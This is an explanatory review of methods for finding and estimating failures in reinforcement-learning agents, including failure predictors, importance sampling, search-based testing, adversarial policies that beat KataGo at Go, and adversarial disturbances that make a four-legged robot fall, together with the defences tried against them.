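The researchers also tried rerunning the starts that had led to failures in training, beginning with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, but one of the five agents repeated none of its old failures. In driving, no agent repeated any of the old failures that could be reused. An agent can learn to handle the particular starts it failed on and still fail on similar ones, so a predictor that generalises is more useful than a list of past failures.

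### Estimating the failure rate

The search shows that the agent can fail but not how often it will. Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate by weighting each failure to correct for the extra tests of dangerous starting states.

Let p(x) be the probability density of start x in normal use and q(x) the density with which the tester chooses it. Each failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The average over all tests is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate, as long as the tester has some chance of choosing every start that can fail. Under that condition, q affects only the variance of the estimate, which is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the agent fails from x.

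Suppose that 99% of starts fail once in a million runs and 1% fail once in 100:

| | Safer starts | Dangerous starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share in normal use | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Share × √(failure probability) | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Best share of tests | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.01 in 10,000. In 10,000 random tests, the tester would expect about one failure and often see none. With importance sampling, they would expect about 50 failures, each weighted by about 1/50. The variance is about 1/26 as large, so the same precision takes about 1/26 as many runs.

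Choosing starts in proportion to the square root of their failure probability gives the most precise estimate, even though half the tests then go to starts that almost never fail. If the tester instead chose starts in direct proportion to their failure probability, 99% of the tests would go to dangerous starts, and a failure from a safer start would count as 101 failures. These rare, heavily weighted failures would add so much variance that the estimate would be no more precise than with random testing.

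To sample this way, the tester draws a start at random, accepts it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws another. In the example, this takes about 500 draws per test, but the rejected starts only have to be run through the network. The researchers also allow powers other than the square root, because a higher power may work better if the network overestimates the risk, and a lower power if it underestimates the risk.

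For driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 runs and random testing 510,000. This 34-fold improvement is much smaller than the 3,100-fold improvement in finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for all failures, while a search only has to find one.

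A better estimate also helps when choosing which agent to deploy. After about 500,000 random tests across the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had never failed, so they could not be ranked from those results. The predictor made it possible to select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

Uesato and colleagues checked the risk estimates against millions of random runs and found them accurate. This is good evidence that the predictor did not miss a large class of failures, at least on these two tasks. If it had, the estimates would often have been far too low.

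In the example above, suppose the network recognises only half of the dangerous starts and scores the other half as safe. Only about 33 of 10,000 tests would go to the unrecognised half, and there would be a 72% chance that none of them failed. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, with nothing to indicate a problem. If one of them did fail, the estimate would be about twice the true rate.

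Xu and colleagues tested the assumption more directly when they re-ran start conditions from training logs with the finished agent. As well as the parking agent, they tested a simulated humanoid and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers using camera images. Many of the individual results had changed:

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures that the finished agent passed | 60% | 59% | 38% |
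| Finished agent's failures that were passes in the log | 30% | 57% | 44% |
| Predictor's ROC-AUC on old results | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Predictor's ROC-AUC on new results | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The predictor in this table is a simple network that learned from the old results without knowing which version of the agent produced each one, but it ranked the finished agent's failures about as well as the old ones. The overall pattern of difficult starts therefore persists through training, although a particular old failure is a poor guide to what the finished agent will do. Some of the changes in outcome are due to chance, because the same agent can pass on one run and fail on another from the same start. A ROC-AUC of about 0.7 is modest, and a tester who relied on this predictor alone would miss many failures.

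Uesato and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer direction. For the humanoid, their network compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the log and moves its estimate towards 50% if none of them is close, so unfamiliar poses get tested. A tester can also run random tests in parallel and use their result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs. The researchers acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

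### Searching over whole episodes

A start condition doesn't always determine what happens later in a run. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that searches over whole episodes, the full sequences of states and actions in a run. STARLA is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The paper tests it on two simulated agents trained by deep Q-learning. One balances a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole), and the other drives an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car). A fault occurs when the cart runs off its track or the car goes over the left edge.

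STARLA looks for episodes that do well on at least one of three measures:

- The total reward is low.
- A random forest predicts a high probability of a fault.
- The agent is uncertain, with little difference on average between the probabilities of its first and second choices of action.

The random forest learns from episodes recorded during training and from random tests of the finished agent. To make this easier, STARLA groups states that have nearly the same Q-value as each other for every action. In Cart-Pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups, and the forest classified 97% of episodes correctly. With much narrower groups, its accuracy fell to 63%.

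STARLA also uses the groups to combine episodes. It cuts one episode at a random state, finds another that passes through a state in the same group, and swaps their endings. It also makes small changes to single states, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from the changed state. A combined episode may be impossible in practice, so STARLA runs the final candidates to check them.

The researchers gave random testing the same number of runs:

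| | Runs | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

These numbers leave out the 1,500 random runs that STARLA starts from. Including them reduces its advantage from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car. Random testing found a fault in 33% of Cart-Pole runs and 13% of Mountain Car runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that rarely fail.

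The final check is also lenient. If the agent's action differs from the candidate episode's, STARLA replaces the agent's observation with the episode's and lets it choose again. The researchers argue that real sensors are noisy and that the two observations are usually similar. But some of the faults may occur only when the agent receives a slightly wrong observation.

STARLA's results may be more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. The researchers trained decision trees to distinguish faulty episodes from normal ones, with a median precision and recall of about 99% in Cart-Pole. One rule describes episodes in which the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the track. An engineer could use this rule to decide what to retrain.

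### Critical states and adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the agent's surroundings throughout the run, as a trained adversary does. For a self-driving car, the algorithm might choose how nearby cars move at each step. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure and a smaller penalty at each step for choosing unlikely actions, so the most likely failure gets the best possible score.

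This requires knowing how likely each action is. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a car trained by deep Q-learning on a simulated three-lane motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with five possible actions, such as braking or changing lane. That gives 390,625 combinations at every step, and drivers react to each other, so the researchers had no realistic probabilities and instead used a reward for reaching critical states.

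They first tried a definition of critical states from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018). A state is critical if the highest Q-value is much higher than the average over all actions, so that acting at random would be much worse than acting well. For example, a state is critical when the car in front brakes hard, but not when the road is empty and a small change in speed hardly matters.

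This definition barely improved the search, because a critical state isn't necessarily dangerous. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides, is in a critical state because most other actions would cause a crash, but it is safe as long as it keeps its position in traffic. And when a crash is unavoidable, all actions have similarly low Q-values, so the state doesn't count as critical.

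Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore asked people to label states as dangerous or safe and trained a network on the labels. The network gives a slightly different score each time it processes the same state. If μ is the average score and σ² is the variance, the search receives a reward of (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h at each step, where h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car in front and β puts μ on a similar scale to h. The less the network's scores vary, the more the search relies on the human labels rather than the distance.

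The researchers compared this with using the distance alone. In runs that ended in a crash, they measured how often the car had broken formal safety rules along the way. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe states rose from 21% to 32%. The crashes found there had more bad driving before them, which gives engineers more to fix, but this doesn't mean the search found more crashes or more likely ones. Without action probabilities, the search no longer targets the most likely failure.

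Huang and colleagues originally proposed critical states to help people decide when to trust a policy. They showed 60 people two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. The better policy crashed once per 700 time steps and the worse one once per 640, but the worse one failed in some simple situations that the better one handled. Some participants saw ten critical states for each policy, some saw ten random states, and others watched a minute of driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy.

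A person can spot a wrong action in a critical state more easily than a missing critical state. An earlier study with 72 people showed participants made-up critical states for the video game Pong. Seeing a wrong action greatly reduced their trust, but leaving out an important state had no significant effect on it. This makes a policy's blind spots hard to detect. A policy that can't recognise ambulances has no reason to give pulling over a high Q-value when one approaches, so this situation wouldn't appear among its critical states, and the person would have to notice that it was missing.

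### Finding different kinds of crash

A search rewarded for any crash may keep finding the same one. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to direct the search toward different kinds of crashes. They tested three driving policies, one of them trained with reinforcement learning, in a simulator. For each policy, they trained two or three adversary vehicles to cause accidents that were the tested car's fault.

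GPT-4o first describes a type of accident, such as a collision while the tested car changes lane to the left, and writes six possible reward functions for causing it. The researchers train adversaries with each function, and a person watches videos of the results and picks the best function. A second reward model then learns to score runs with the intended accident higher than runs with a different accident or one that wasn't the tested car's fault. Finally, the adversaries train again with both rewards.

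For the policy trained by reinforcement learning, these are the shares of runs in which two adversaries caused the intended accident:

| Road and accident | Handwritten reward | Language model's reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, left lane change | 26% | 74% | 90% |
| Motorway, right lane change | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Motorway, rear-end | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| Roundabout, left lane change | 1% | 9% | 9% |
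| Roundabout, right lane change | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 5% | 16% | 22% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the method trains separate adversaries for each type of accident, while the handwritten reward has to cover all three. Even so, the handwritten reward almost never led to two of the three types on the motorway, so a tester who used only that reward might have concluded that the car handled them well.

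Results on the roundabout were weak. With three adversaries, neither method caused any left-lane-change accidents for this policy, and for the other two policies the handwritten reward sometimes did better. A person still has to choose the best reward function for each type of accident, although the paper describes the reward design as automatic. The percentages measure how easily an adversary can cause a crash, not how often one would happen in ordinary traffic.

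### Comparing searches on equal budgets

Xu and colleagues gave each search method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that weren't already in the training log. One method ranked random start conditions with a failure predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did. Two others, a genetic algorithm and hill climbing, modified known failures to increase the predicted risk. INDAGO, an earlier testing tool, introduced this combination of search and failure predictor, and *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extended it by also rewarding variety in the start conditions.

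They also proposed a new kind of predictor. An ordinary one goes straight from the start condition to a probability of failure. Theirs is a world model, a network that learns from every step in the training log to predict what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change. It simulates several possible runs from each start and averages their predicted failures. These are the average numbers of new failures in 50 runs, with ten copies of each predictor working together:

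| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, ranking | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| World model, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| World model, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| World model, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

Random testing found an average of fewer than one new failure in Parking and DonkeyCar, and no more than four on the humanoid. The gains over random testing are smaller than the 3,100-fold improvement that Uesato and colleagues reported, partly because these agents fail more often than theirs. This humanoid falls in about 7% of runs, so even a perfect search could be only about 15 times better than random testing.

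No search method was best in every environment. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Ranking avoided such copies by drawing new starting conditions. Simulating the run helped most where the outcome depended on events during the run. In DonkeyCar, removing the simulated runs reduced the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.39 to 0.18. On the humanoid, removing them made almost no difference, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

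All these predictors need the training log, which an outside tester may not have. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares methods that don't need it, on four agents that fail in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. The paper's own method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly but starts with the conditions that a person expects to be hardest, such as a pole that is already falling quickly. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz alter earlier tests and are guided mainly by low rewards. These are the average numbers of tests before the first failure:

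| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In Cart-Pole, the two reward-guided methods took more than four times as many tests as random testing. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which runs came close to failing. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn low rewards and draw the search away from the real failures. Mountain Car suits MDPFuzz because low rewards surround the failures, while the human guess about the hardest starts was slightly wrong. But MDPFuzz's count of 96 leaves out 2,000 preparatory runs, and including them would put it well behind Prior Random Testing.

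## Trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A failure predictor trained on an agent's own log can't learn about states the agent rarely reached, but an adversary that plays against the agent may still steer it into them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won 97% of its games against a setting of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, although amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo's policy came from reinforcement learning, and the tests used the game itself, so there was no gap between a simulator and the real world. A failure state here is a position that KataGo could still win but in which it plays a losing move.

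### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties. If the opponent fills all of them, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

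V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for positions already examined after move c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average estimates so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely examined. The more positions the search has examined after a move, the more likely KataGo is to play it.

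KataGo trains by playing against itself. The network learns to predict which moves the search rated best and which side won, and the stronger network then improves the next search.

Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. More visits can correct the network's errors, but the network also determines which moves the search examines. Suppose the network gives the only saving move a probability of 0.1%, and the search has so far rated all moves equally. The search then gives that move about 4 of 4,096 visits, which will help only if the network detects the danger within a few moves. With 10 million visits, the move gets about 10,000.

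### Training against a fixed copy

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained only the adversary, whereas in self-play both sides improve together. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary searches much as KataGo does, except that on KataGo's turns it samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. This ignores KataGo's own search, but simulating that search at every step would take far more computing.

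The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early version. They switched to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the computer scoring rules. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed and won on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

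The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But another adversary learned to exploit the patch by setting up positions where whoever plays next in a shared corner loses stones there. The right move in these positions is to pass, which the patched program couldn't do.

Training from scratch against the patched program produced a very different attack, which also beats KataGo without the patch.

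### A ring of stones

The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, as even an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses so many stones at once that it loses the game.

The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one such game against a later version of KataGo. The outline of the ring was in place by move 98. KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 210 but chose the wrong move, and the adversary captured the ring on move 217.

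In these games, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, so its confidence gives no useful warning of the loss.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network may have learned a simple way of passing information about liberties from stone to stone. This method works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails when the stones form a loop. Such loops are so rare in self-play that training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

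The ring is fully visible to the policy, unlike the ambulance that looks like any other white vehicle. More training on the right positions could therefore fix the problem in principle.

### How often the attack worked

These are the results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
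| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. That setting was tested in only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

Wang and colleagues put the training cost at 14% of KataGo's own. A later estimate of KataGo's training lowered this to 10%.

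Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves, and a player that loses to amateurs should win no games against either program.

People can use the attack more flexibly than the trained adversary can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other programs, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to use.

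### Average strength and worst-case positions

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single rating of playing strength can't represent this cycle. It can only measure how well a program does against the usual range of opponents.

KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese news report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin needed a two-stone start to win narrowly, while Pelrine could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win.

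Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these failures before.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first, training on hand-made positions. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against patched versions, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from these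 attacks to KataGo's training, and the researchers also attacked the May 2024 version.

The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo.

The third was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble with a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

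None of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries:

| Program | Visits | Attack | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 10% | 97% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | 65,536 | Ring | 13% | 27% |
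| May 2024, hand-made positions | 4,096 | Ring | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024, hand-made positions | 65,536 | Ring | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Ring, separate attacker | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, final attacker | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, final attacker | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 467% | 78% |

The 467% figure is high only because the transformer program had so little training. Most of it comes from training the original adversary, and adapting that adversary took less computing than training the transformer. The result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, but a larger transformer with as much training as KataGo might still do better.

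In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that should have died then survives. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids, yet Wu found that its predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of the rule was in force. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, Wu suggests that the network ignores the rule because it almost never matters.

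### Why patching known failures was not enough

Wu points out in the same comment that ring positions differ in many ways, including ring size, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties each group has. Each combination can call for different tactics. People immediately recognize the shared danger, but KataGo learned to handle the examples in its training without learning what they have in common.

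Testing with the old adversary is misleading. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits. The researchers had started the new adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings, and it still found a ring attack.

As in the driving tests, an adversary that has found one reliable failure isn't rewarded for finding others, so a 97% win rate doesn't show how many other kinds there are. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking the passing trick, and the gift attack came from an adversary that started from the same early version.

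### The defences did make attacks harder

At 4,096 visits, no attack on a defended version of KataGo came close to the original 97% win rate. The later attacks also took more computing. The original adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). The adversaries trained against the December 2023 and May 2024 versions took about 4,500 and 3,700, including the earlier adversaries they built on. As a share of KataGo's own training compute, shown in the table, the computing hardly rose because KataGo had also trained for longer.

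The nine rounds gave better protection than the table suggests. The adversary that won 59% of games at 4,096 visits had taken part in all nine rounds, which an outside attacker could not do. The separately trained adversary won only 4% at that setting and had stopped improving with training. At low search, however, the defence did not increase the compute needed for an attack. The separately trained adversary needed only about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

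The protected version was weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had been through the nine rounds.

Human attackers also had a harder time. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new ring attacks against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. But another, which uses a larger ring, worked at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo was limited to a single visit.

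Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any particular attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

### Newer networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original ring attack, the network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, tests on recorded games can't reveal what a new adversary would find. The networks were also trained on human games instead of self-play, so the result may not apply to KataGo.

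KataGo introduced transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published an attack newly trained against them, so it is unknown how well they handle rings.

Players still regard the weakness as real. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, said that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He said this on a livestream, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

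### What carries over to other policies

Go suits this kind of attack unusually well because the adversary can play millions of games against a fixed copy of the program, make any legal move and lose without consequences. In most other settings, no one is trying to make the policy fail, and physical limits rule out many attacks. The result matters more where someone could gain from causing the failure and can practise on a copy of the policy first.

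The failure of the patches is more likely to apply elsewhere, because retraining on known failures is a common way to repair a policy. A repaired policy should be tested against a new adversary trained against it. Researchers have also run this cycle of attack, retraining and renewed attack on a four-legged robot.

Go also shows that an oracle doesn't need to be better than the policy overall. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can nearly always save the ring. The amateur could therefore label KataGo's mistakes in these positions, but only after something else had found the positions.

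## Disturbances that make a four-legged robot fall

An adversary for a walking robot needs stricter limits than one in Go, which can make any legal move, because a hard enough push will knock over any robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for small disturbances that make ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, fall. The policies they tested had been trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers trained the adversaries in simulation too, then repeated some of the attacks on the real robot. A failure here is a fall or a collision involving the robot's body, and a failure state is one from which disturbances within the limits can cause a failure.

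### The two policies

The simpler policy is a blind walker, a small network with no information about the ground ahead. It receives 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, the positions and speeds of the 12 joints, and the previous target for each joint. It outputs new joint targets, which a conventional controller turns into motor torques. It has no memory, and its training included no random pushes.

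The winning team used the second policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition that the US defence research agency held in tunnels and caves. This policy also receives 208 measurements of ground height and a short history of joint movements, and its network has a memory. Its training included random noise and pushes, a technique called domain randomisation, and it rarely fails in real use.

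### What the adversary is rewarded for

The adversary is another network trained by reinforcement learning, while the walking policy stays fixed. Against the competition policy, it receives the same observations as the policy and chooses a disturbance 50 times a second. Its reward at each step is

−1 + c₁g + c₂(ω₁² + ω₂²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ|/τ_limit − 1)

The −1 is a penalty for every step the robot stays up. The tilt g is −1 when the robot stands level and rises towards 1 as it tips over. ω₁ and ω₂ are the body's roll and pitch speeds, and the last term adds up how far each joint's torque τ exceeds its limit.

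With one set of weights the researchers used (c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 0.05, c₃ = 5), the adversary receives a reward of −1.1 while the robot stands level and still. Making the body roll at 2 radians per second adds 0.2, and pushing one joint 10% over its torque limit adds 0.5. These increases let the adversary learn what unsettles the robot long before it causes a fall. Training took 240 iterations with the full reward, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term.

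An adversary trained simply to lower the walking policy's own reward never made the robot fall. The walking policy loses points for missing the commanded speed or using too much torque, and a fall ends those losses. If clumsy walking loses one point per step, the adversary does better by keeping the robot stumbling for 500 steps than by making it fall after 50.

### Smooth disturbances

An adversary trained with this reward alone tends to jump between extremes, such as from the largest possible error to the left to the largest to the right. Real sensor errors change more gradually, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes.

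The penalty grows with the product of one number from each layer of the adversary's network, the largest total of absolute weights feeding into any one unit. In this type of network, the product is an upper limit on how sharply the outputs can respond to the inputs. For example, if the product is 3 and no input changes by more than 0.01 between two steps, no disturbance can change by more than 0.03. To keep the penalty low, the adversary has to find attacks that work without sudden jumps.

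Disturbances in attacks on the competition policy were also limited to changing by a tenth of their maximum per step, so they took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

### Limits on each disturbance

These are the limits for attacks on the competition policy:

| Disturbance | Limit | Used on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s | Yes |
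| Commanded turning speed | ±0.5 radians per second | Yes |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° | Yes |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | No |

The researchers based the 3° limit on a comparison of the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements. The error peaked at almost 3° while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and it tends to be larger on rough or slippery ground. They did not disturb the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. The forces on the feet represent stumbles and slips, and 15 N is only about the weight of 1.5 kg.

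Within these limits, no single type of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or forces) made the competition policy fall, but any combination of two types could. Testing each type separately would therefore have missed these failures.

### Random pushes, people and the adversary

Engineers usually test a walking robot's balance by pushing it. The standards organisation ASTM began developing a standard way to do this because none existed, according to its *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023).

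Shi and colleagues compared their adversary with four kinds of push test from earlier research. The blind walker had to walk forwards at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in the simulator, with pushes on its body of up to 100 N along each axis:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions that changed every two seconds
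- a random shove lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The 1,000 trials show that random pushes of that kind rarely make the robot fall, but they give no information about well-timed pushes.

The adversary had one advantage in this comparison, because it could change its push at every step. A second experiment reduced that advantage. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated blind walker with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and could override the sideways and turning commands. They limited the adversary to five changes a second and removed its access to the joint readings. Only three volunteers made the robot fall in their five minutes, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, while the adversary took 1.4 seconds. However, five minutes is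 very little practice, and a person who had studied the adversary's attacks might do much better, as happened in Go.

The researchers trained another walker with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a walker trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100 N limit still made it fall.

### The same attack on the real robot

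The researchers couldn't reproduce precisely timed forces on the real robot's feet, so in the hardware trials they only altered the commands and added errors to the orientation estimate. They tested the competition policy on flat ground.

With orientation errors of up to 3°, both the simulated robot and the real one lost their balance. The researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, both robots stayed up.

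This is good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for this kind of fall, since it predicted both a failure and a success. But the match covers only one attack at two strengths. Shi and colleagues also report only whether each attack worked, not a failure rate over many runs.

It is also weaker evidence about normal use. The errors are realistic in size, but the adversary times them to the robot's movements and coordinates them with the commands. An orientation estimate that is sometimes wrong by 3° will not usually be wrong in the most harmful direction at the most harmful moment. The researchers call the risk of such failures in operation non-negligible, but they did not estimate how often a harmful sequence would occur by chance. Importance sampling could in principle provide that estimate but would need a realistic model of how sensor errors and commands vary over time.

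### Attack, retraining and a new attack

The researchers first tried the full cycle on the blind walker. Their first adversary could push forwards, backwards and to only one side, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the policy against these attacks and then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The new adversary also made the robot fall, mostly by pushing it towards the side that the first adversary could not.

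In a similar test, they trained a walker with random pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. A second retraining made it more stable in both directions. The researchers had deliberately left these gaps in the training, so the tests show that the cycle can find a known weakness, but not how many rounds an ordinary policy would need.

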